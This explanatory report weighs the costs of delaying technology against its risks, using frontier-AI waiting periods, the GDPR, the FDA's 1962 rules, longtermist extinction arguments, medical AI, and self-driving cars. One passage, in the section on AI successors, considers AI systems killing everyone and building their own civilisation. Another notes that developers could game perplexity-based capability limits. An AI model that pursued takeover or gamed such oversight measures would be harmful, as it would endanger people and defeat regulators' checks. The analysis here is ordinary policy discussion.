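The forecasters expect a larger effect from waiting periods, which recur with every new model. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

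| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

All these estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period when AI increasingly does its own research. The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of models might reach a critical level of ability. Even if all research stopped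 during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

The steps can be useful even though they have little effect on dates. If 100 people use the time to protect the weights from theft, the company becomes safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon. The small effect on dates also means the delay gives rivals less of an opening than six weeks suggests. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but one day's trading so soon after the company's stock market debut is a poor measure of what the delay will cost.

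*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected to industry self-regulation in September, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader does have mixed incentives, because it risks its position if it slows down alone but could gain from a rule that slows all the companies and preserves their current ranking.

OpenAI proposed such a common rule on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If every leading developer kept to them, the limits would work like the rule that binds both firms in the release game.

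The developers would first have to agree on a measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

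A law could replace trust between companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, and limits on speed. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make its companies slow down with very little preparation.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. The United States can probably slow down alone for a few months without losing its lead, if that is enough. If it takes years, an American law without an agreement would give Chinese developers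 time to catch up before the safety work was done.

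## Judging whether lost innovation can be recovered

A loss is survivable if whoever bears it can carry on afterwards and later make it up. A developer that loses its lead while it tests a model may win the lead back, but not if it runs out of money during the tests. Whether a loss is survivable also depends on whose loss is being judged. A delay can close a firm without doing its country lasting damage, and an industry that one country loses can carry on elsewhere.

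### The firm, the country and humanity

Suppose a start-up has €1.5 million in the bank and spends €250,000 a month while it waits to sell its only product. A three-month delay would use up half its money, and an eight-month delay would force it to close unless investors put in more. A frontier developer can lose hundreds of millions of dollars to a late release and stay in business because it has other models to sell.

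When the start-up fails, its country may lose very little. The engineers find other jobs, and if the product was a good idea, another firm may build it a year or two later. The country loses more if a whole industry moves away, since specialised suppliers, experienced staff and knowledgeable investors tend to go with it. When the United States tightened its drug approval law in 1962, some American companies began launching new drugs abroad first. They could not export a drug that the government had not approved, so they had to build factories in other countries. The United States still kept a very large drug industry, helped by its huge home market. A small country would have less reason to expect its firms to stay or return.

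Humanity can recover from most delays in innovation, because someone elsewhere usually makes the invention eventually, but the people who needed it in the meantime may not recover. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Approvals then sped up, and American doctors eventually had roughly the same choice of drugs as doctors elsewhere, but this came too late for an American who died in 1970 of a stroke that one of those drugs would have prevented.

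### A lost year and a slower pace

A one-time delay and a lower rate of progress can look alike for a decade. The table shows an economy that starts at 100 and would normally grow by 3% a year. In one case, it doesn't grow for a year and then returns to 3% growth. In the other, it grows by 2.8% every year.

| Years from now | 3% growth | One lost year, then 3% growth | 2.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
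| 10 | 134 | 130 (2.9% lower) | 132 (1.9% lower) |
| 30 | 243 | 236 (2.9% lower) | 229 (5.7% lower) |
| 50 | 438 | 426 (2.9% lower) | 398 (9.3% lower) |

The economy that lost a year stays one year behind. The economy growing at 2.8% is about eight months behind after ten years, two years behind after 30, and three and a half years behind after 50. For the first 15 years, slower growth looks like the smaller loss.

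An economy that loses a year of growth and then returns to its old pace stays a year behind. To catch up, it would have to grow faster than before, and at 3.3% a year that would take about ten years. This is plausible for a country that can copy existing inventions, but much harder for one that has to invent things itself. Even a country that catches up does not recover the output it lost in the meantime.

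A 30-day hold on the public release of every model resembles the lost year, because the public stays 30 days behind. When some American models arrived late in Europe, the delay was mostly of this kind. A rule that stops all work for a month after each new model is more like slower growth. If the rule loses four months of progress a year, the public is 20 months behind after five years.

A hold on release can also slow progress indirectly. Developers that earn less may spend less on research, new firms may not enter the market, and small firms may avoid growing to a size at which stricter rules apply. The best evidence on such effects comes from outside AI.

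### New apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%. Using a model of how people choose between apps, the paper estimates that consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, once every available app dates from the period when fewer were launched.

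This estimate depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they could predict perfectly, they would abandon only the failures, and users would hardly notice. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, so the missing apps included nearly their full share of successes. When Janßen and colleagues assume developers have the slight foresight implied by the difference between these two declines, the estimated loss falls from 32% to 17.5%. If people can replace one app with another much more easily than Janßen and colleagues estimate, the original 32% falls to about 13%.

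The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. Within a year, 42% of the apps made by EU developers had disappeared, but so had 38% to 50% of those from six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, but the apps may have disappeared for another reason.

In a response to the study, University of Oxford researchers (2022) argue that Google removed the apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would soon have to meet a newer technical standard, and it was getting better at detecting copies and other poor-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, much the same as before.

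Google's clean-up convincingly explains many of the exits, but the apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage. The estimate of lasting loss is based on the fall in new apps rather than on the exits. By late 2018 the number of new apps had halved on Apple's store too, which Google's clean-up can't explain. However, the decline on both stores began well before May 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the market may have been filling up.

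Their survey of 650 German app developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it may understate the loss.

It is less clear how long the shortage lasted. In 2020 the Play Store was gaining only about 60,000 new apps a quarter, down from 200,000 before the decline. But the total number of apps was back to over three million by 2022, according to a Wikipedia entry quoted in the University of Oxford response. Neither number shows whether users had as many good apps to choose from as before.

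The law also had benefits. Janßen and colleagues value the fall in apps' requests for sensitive data at no more than about $11 a year per user, against a loss of about $29 from the smaller choice of apps. Both figures are shaky. The $29 depends on how users respond to prices, which the researchers had no good way to measure, and the $11 leaves out any improvement in how companies store and share the data they already have.

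### French firms with 49 workers

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 workers. The firm must then create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how invention changes when it becomes more expensive for a firm to grow.

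Larger firms are generally more likely to file patents, but the share that do so drops sharply just below 50 workers. Stronger evidence comes from firms whose foreign markets suddenly grew for reasons largely unrelated to the firms themselves. Most responded by patenting more, but firms just below 50 workers responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past that size.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%. In their model, this lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, which would leave output about 5% lower after 50 years. They put the loss to consumers at 2.2% of consumption or more, in addition to a loss of roughly the same size that earlier studies found by looking only at production. About four fifths of the lost innovation comes from affected firms innovating less, including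 firms far above the threshold.

The 5.7% is a calculation, since nobody can observe France without these rules. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the size of the implied tax, half of their results fell between about 1% and 10%. The model also ties growth to domestic innovation, but French firms can also use ideas from abroad, so the true effect on growth may be smaller.

Some firms may also under-report their staff to stay below 50. Other economists have found that fewer firms cluster just below the threshold in social security records, which are harder to manipulate. Aghion and colleagues reply that their main estimate compares firms with 10 to 45 workers to firms with 50 to 100, so it does not rely on the suspicious cases at 49. This defends the 5.7% figure well, though false staff numbers could still distort the data just below 50.

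The lost patents were mostly for minor improvements. Firms with fewer than 50 workers showed hardly any drop in the tenth of patents that later inventors cited most. A major invention earns enough to cover the cost of crossing the threshold, while a small improvement may not. Taking this into account reduces the estimated loss only to between 4.4% and 5.3%, partly because small improvements are valuable too. App developers seem to differ because they often can't tell before launch whether they have a major success, so an upfront cost also stops some of the best products.

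The study does not count the benefits of the labour rules, such as greater security for workers. The burden it describes is also heavier than the one American thresholds place on frontier developers. At a profit margin of 10%, a $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 2% of its profit, which is close to the French figure. But the audit fee is largely fixed, whereas the cost of the French rules rises with the size of the firm.

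### The missing drugs

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, and removed the time limit. These amendments are a closer comparison than the GDPR or French labour law for a rule that demands proof before an AI system goes on sale.

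In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To test whether the number would have fallen anyway, he modeled drug introductions up to 1962, mainly from market size. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the 1962 law. A comparison with Britain supports most of this. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

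Peltzman argued that the decline was a loss because the missing drugs would have been useful. If doctors had been wasting money on new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience, but on average the drugs kept their share of the market. Hospitals, where expert committees often choose the drugs, were slower to buy them. A year after launch, new drugs made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14.0% elsewhere. After four years the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% elsewhere.

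The law looks better in light of reviews by the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation. Peltzman read them strictly, counting a drug as doubtful if they suggested it might not work or might be no better than a cheaper one. By this standard, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were doubtful (20%), compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (about 10%), although the difference could be due to chance.

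The number of sound drugs fell too. If those shares hold for all the new drugs of each period, companies introduced about 30 sound drugs and seven doubtful ones each year before the law, and about 15 sound drugs and one or two doubtful ones each year after it. Two or three sound drugs disappeared for every doubtful one. Peltzman concluded that consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year at the time.

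Peltzman's use of sales to judge whether drugs work is the weakest part of his argument. A patient who recovers after taking a pill can't easily tell whether it helped, and without a controlled trial the doctor often can't either, so a useless drug can sell well for years. The count of sound drugs avoids this problem, but it treats a breakthrough and a slight variation on an old drug as equal. The paper also leaves out most effects on safety, although Peltzman reports that a companion study of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the law look worse.

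Economists still disagree about how good the drugs lost to the 1962 law would have been, and the number of lives lost depends on this. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who wrote in 2024 that the law has led to "six decades of lost lives". They add that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster that prompted it, in which thalidomide, a drug sold in Europe, caused severe deformities in babies. They are right that the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. But Peltzman notes that some American doctors had received it for experimental use, with little supervision, and the 1962 law gave the FDA control over such experiments.

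Even if Peltzman was right about drugs, checks on frontier models need not have a similar effect. Drug trials take years, while most current rules for these models require documents rather than proof. His result is a better guide to what could happen to medical AI if regulators required lengthy trials for every product.

### Whether approval creates demand

Regulation could also help a market grow by making buyers more confident. If many products are bad and buyers can't tell which, they may avoid the good ones too. An official certificate could then raise demand by more than it costs. A private company might struggle to do the same, because people who hadn't paid could still learn its verdicts, and buyers would distrust a certifier paid by the manufacturers.

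Peltzman raised the possibility that doctors would trust new drugs more once the government certified that they worked, which could make up for there being fewer of them, but his data do not support it. Each important new drug accounted for about 0.1% of prescriptions a year after its launch, both before 1962 and after certification began. The combined share for a year's important new drugs fell from 1.58% of prescriptions to 0.57%, so any increase in doctors' trust was too small to offset the drop in the number of drugs.

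Buyers of AI may be warier than doctors were in 1962, when the FDA was already checking that drugs were safe. A hospital that has never used a diagnostic model might well buy a certified one sooner than an uncertified one. But anyone who counts extra demand as a benefit of an AI rule should have evidence that certification has raised sales in a similar market.

### The case from irreversible harm

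There is a strong argument for waiting to release a technology if delay only postpones its benefits but early release could do irreparable damage. Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes an extreme version of this argument. Barnett (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* before criticising it. Faster technological progress might save billions of lives. Human extinction would end billions of lives and also rule out a future in which people spread into space, which Bostrom estimates could hold far more than 10²³ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth 10²³ ÷ 10¹², or 100 billion lives.

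Delay loses very little compared with extinction, because the possible future is so long. If that future would last a billion years, starting it a year late loses a billionth of it, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it on average. Lowering the risk by that much would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

The argument also applies to much smaller harms. A company can sell a product a month later, but it can't bring back someone killed by a faulty system. At any scale, the argument depends on people being able to make up what they lose by waiting, and several replies dispute that they can.

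### People who die waiting

Barnett's main reply is that if advanced AI would speed up medicine, a ten-year delay would mean that nearly a billion people who might have lived die of disease and ageing. At the current rate of about 62 million deaths a year from all causes, the number is closer to 620 million, which is still an enormous loss that nobody can reverse.

This shows that people cannot always make up for lost innovation. Delay can still be justified, because the lost innovation must be weighed against extinction, which is also irreversible. Barnett accepts this, and would delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one.

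Both judgements are correct if only people alive today count. In a population of 8.2 billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. Even if AI would have saved everyone who dies during the wait, a one-year delay loses 62 million lives but prevents 820 million expected deaths. The ten-year delay loses 620 million lives and prevents only 82 million expected deaths.

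The second judgement changes if future people count equally, even if their number is not astronomical. Adding 54 billion people who would otherwise never be born makes one percentage point worth about 620 million lives, enough to balance the ten-year delay. Those 54 billion people equal about four centuries of births at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year. So the disagreement is less about settling space than about whether it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Many philosophers think it is not, or that it matters much less than a death. Bostrom's own 2026 calculation leaves future people out.

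### AI successors and distant forecasts

Barnett also objects that AI is not like an asteroid. An asteroid could leave the Earth empty, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own, which might spread through space. He would still consider this a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not the loss of the whole future.

This objection defeats Bostrom's argument only if the AI civilisation would be about as good as the human one. AI systems might have no experiences, in which case nobody would enjoy what they built. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should matter morally. But nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences, and any they had could be mostly bad. If we gave them a 50% chance of being as valuable as people, the expected loss would halve, but half of 10²³ lives is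 still far more than we could lose through any delay. The objection is much stronger for someone who already doubts such large numbers.

Barnett finds it unbelievable that anyone can predict the effects of an AI policy over billions of years, since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30. His objection defeats the version of the argument that relies on tiny changes in extinction risk, because nobody can tell whether a particular rule lowers that risk by one in a trillion or raises it by the same amount. If both are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, however many lives the future might hold.

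The objection that no one can forecast the far future is much weaker when the change in risk is several percentage points. People can know that extinction would be permanent without forecasting the next billion years. But to justify a delay, they also need to know that it makes extinction less likely, and estimates of what a month of safety research achieves are still mostly guesses.

Barnett doubts that delay does much for safety. He points out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and improved the design. This is a strong argument for releasing products whose failures people can survive and study, but it does not apply to a failure that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. A commenter on his post, titotal, adds that if people learn to handle a technology as it spreads, they will find it harder to adapt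 when it spreads very fast. That favours steady deployment over both a long halt and a rush.

### Rules that never end

A temporary rule can become permanent. The requirement to prove that drugs work has lasted more than 60 years, although legislators passed it in response to a single scandal. If an AI rule lowers the rate of growth instead of only delaying it by a year, the loss increases for as long as the rule lasts.

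Slower growth is serious for every generation that lives with it, but humanity can still recover from it. If there is a limit to what technology can achieve, a slower civilisation reaches the same limit later. A permanent ban, however, could rule out the future that Bostrom wants to protect as surely as extinction would. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point but has a 2% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent pause would be as bad as extinction. The pause then does more harm than good, even for someone who cares only about the distant future.

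This reply can therefore defeat the case for a particular pause on the argument's own terms. It is weaker against a pause that ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, although they might keep renewing it. It has almost no force against a 30-day test of each model, because research continues during the test.

A country that permanently loses its AI industry may also lose jobs, tax revenue and influence for decades, and its government has good reason to count those losses. But if the same work continues abroad, humanity loses little innovation, so the country's losses don't answer an argument about extinction. They do show a limit to acting alone, because if developers move somewhere with weaker checks, the country loses the industry and everyone still faces the risk.

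## Choosing slower, verified systems for high-stakes uses

A hospital can use one language model to draft appointment letters and suggest insulin doses. Staff can correct a mistake in a letter with a phone call, but a wrong dose can kill a patient within hours. The hospital would gain little by holding back the letters until after a clinical trial, but using the model for doses without one would be reckless. Requiring proof for each use, as the EU's high-risk rules do, can therefore delay far fewer benefits than holding back the whole model.

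How much proof is worth waiting for depends on five features of the use. A hospital, regulator or buyer can check each feature by asking a question.

| Feature | Question to ask | Reason to start early | Reason to wait for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | What is the worst that one wrong output can do? | It wastes time or money | It can kill or injure |
| Reversibility | Who can undo the error, and how fast? | Staff can correct it the same day | Nobody can |
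| Time until it shows | When would we notice, and who is checking? | Within hours | After years, or never |
| Reach | How many people would one fault affect before we could switch the system off? | A few patients on one ward | Everyone who uses the product |
| Present alternative | What happens to these people today? | They get poor care or none | They already get good care |

A faulty program misreads the same kind of scan in every clinic that runs it, whereas a tired radiologist's mistakes are limited to one clinic. Using software can still be worth that risk when the alternative is bad enough. A tool that misses 15% of cancers (an invented figure) would be a poor replacement for two experienced radiologists, but a great improvement for patients who would otherwise wait a year for anyone to look at their scan.

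### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach patients without the kind of trial that a new drug needs. The FDA usually clears them through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that this lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next, because the older device may never have had a proper trial either.

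*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

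That doesn't prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, an even stronger link than the one with missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Large companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to look for them. If so, a small firm's product could seem safe only because nobody has examined it.

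A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Of the 903 devices it followed, 7.8% of those without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences between devices, such as whether they included hardware, it estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall in its first year without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around each estimate is much larger than the gap between them.

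Suppose a regulator required a study for each of 100 devices that would otherwise launch without one. The raw rates imply about five fewer recalls, while the adjusted rates imply about one fewer in the first year. More than 90 devices that would never have faced a recall would arrive late. Recalls alone are therefore a weak reason to require a study of every device. The case for a study is much stronger when errors are dangerous and slow to show. Recalls also miss devices that work as designed but don't help patients.

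### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so hospitals had good reason to want an early warning. Epic, which sells software for patient records, released a prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

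Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients, they got 0.63, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and got 0.65.

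The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) reports that the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it sent alerts for 18% of patients. That is about 6,900 patients, only 843 of whom had sepsis. When seven out of eight alerts are false, staff soon learn to ignore them.

These results came out in 2021, three years after the model's release, but a hospital could have checked the model much sooner. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days, so a hospital can run a model silently, without sending alerts, and compare its scores with patients' outcomes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) describes four health systems that ran the old model silently alongside its replacement. One of them, Emory Healthcare,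 recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months. Delaying deployment in 2018 for a silent trial of that length would have withheld very little benefit from patients, since the model missed most cases.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found that it beat the first version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But when they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts, so hospitals still need to test the model locally even when it has performed well elsewhere.

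Caution can also keep a bad tool in use. More than 100 organisations were still running the first version of Epic's tool in August 2025, almost three years after Epic released a better one. Hospitals that delay replacing a poor system should consider the patients it fails in the meantime as well as the risk of the new one.

### What Swedish women gained and lost by waiting

Mistakes take much longer to show up in cancer screening than in sepsis detection. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each X-ray. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each woman's images, sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and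 marked suspicious areas.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers diagnosed in the next two years that screening had missed | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Some of the extra cancers were non-trivial. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reports 270 early-stage invasive cancers in the AI group, compared with 217 in the other group. The callback figures come from Healio's *Q&A* (2025).

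The trial's main purpose was to count the cancers that screening missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a final result of 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% reduction cited in news reports could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer missed cancers to 18% more. The trial did achieve its more modest aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

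The final result came four years and nine months after the first woman joined the study. Recruiting women faster could have shortened the 20 months of enrolment, but not the two years of follow-up needed for missed cancers to appear.

AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a country that screens a million women a year had waited from the trial's interim results in 2023 until January 2026 to adopt it, the country would have found roughly 3,500 fewer cancers at screening. The delay would have caused far fewer deaths than that, because doctors would have found some of these cancers later and still treated them successfully, and others might never have caused harm.

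In return, the country learned that using one radiologist instead of two for most women did not lead to a large rise in missed cancers. If it had switched everyone at once and the AI had been missing aggressive tumours, two million women might have been screened before the problem became clear. The existing service was also good, so the case for waiting was stronger than it would be in a country with hardly any radiologists.

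The trial reduced the harm from waiting by giving more than 53,000 women AI-supported screening while it was still being tested, with at least one radiologist reading every case. After the interim results, a health service could have expanded the screening gradually and kept counting missed cancers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, still recommends continuous monitoring. The results come from one country, one type of X-ray machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced, so a clinic with junior staff would be wise to check its own figures too.

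### RAND's case for imperfect cars

Human driving, the current alternative to self-driving cars, is very dangerous. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how many lives self-driving cars would save under 500 sets of assumptions. In all 500, an early launch saved more lives over the long term than waiting.

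Two of these scenarios show why.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars in the early scenario improve faster because they learn from driving more miles. The public also gets used to them sooner, so more people are already using them when they become very safe.

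In a simplified version, 40,000 people would die in crashes each year without self-driving cars, and the cars' share of miles and their safety both rise in a straight line. Launching early then saves 840,000 lives by 2070, while launching late saves 432,000. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most are saved later, when many excellent cars are on the road.

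Safety at launch therefore hardly affects the total number of lives saved. If the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers but still reached the same standard by 2035, they would cause about 30 extra deaths in the first year and a half, and the early launch would still save 834,000 lives. Few people would accept that trade-off, particularly because the dead would include pedestrians who never chose to ride in the cars. The calculation also depends on the cars improving as planned. If they permanently stayed only 10% safer than human drivers, the early launch would save only about 96,000 lives by 2070, and waiting for the better car would be the right choice.

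It is also hard to act on a small improvement because nobody can tell in advance that a car is 10% safer than a human driver. Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a company would need roughly 100 million miles of driving to distinguish a 10% improvement from luck. For deaths, which are far rarer, it would need about 33 billion miles. An 80% reduction in injury crashes would show up within a few million miles, so a regulator who requires a large improvement can get an answer much sooner.

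Kalra's husband was running a self-driving technology company when RAND published the work. RAND discloses this and says he had no influence on it.

### Waymo's record and Cruise's collapse

Waymo's rollout differs from both of RAND's scenarios. It has expanded city by city, and on the crash measures it reports, its cars are far more than 10% safer than human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

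| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo is judging its own product, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, publishes the data and has had its methods peer reviewed. It adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the advantage over a sober, attentive driver is smaller. The comparison also leaves out motorways and snow.

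Waymo does not yet claim a lower death rate than human drivers, because its cars have driven too few miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national average, which is too few for a reliable comparison. But the evidence on injuries is strong enough to estimate the harm from delay. When its cars were driving four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. Taking them off the road for a month would therefore lead to nearly four more such crashes, if average human drivers made the same trips.

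A system with a good average safety record can still have a dangerous fault. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars that may drive past school buses while children are getting on or off. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped, then moved off while a pupil was crossing. Waymo said it finished updating the software in November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that.

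Because every car runs much the same software, such a fault can affect the whole fleet. Grounding all the cars would protect children at bus stops but expose everyone else to more crashes. A regulator could avoid most of those extra crashes by keeping the cars off school bus routes only at the start and end of the school day until tests show that the repair works.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a company loses the trust of its regulators. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2024), Cruise left the dragging out of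 its written report to NHTSA and did not correct the omission in a later report, even though it had given the agency a video of the dragging. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The fine was trivial compared with the other consequences. By January 2024, the robotaxis had been idle for months and several federal agencies were investigating (Michigan Public, 2024). General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). It stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Its chief executive blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Fortune, 2024), so the crash may not have been the only cause. But months without service would have made both problems worse.

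### Adding public trust to the calculation

RAND's researchers had warned of a backlash. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves said that if the public was unprepared, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Kalra concluded that the best time to launch was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly safer than average and nearly perfect.

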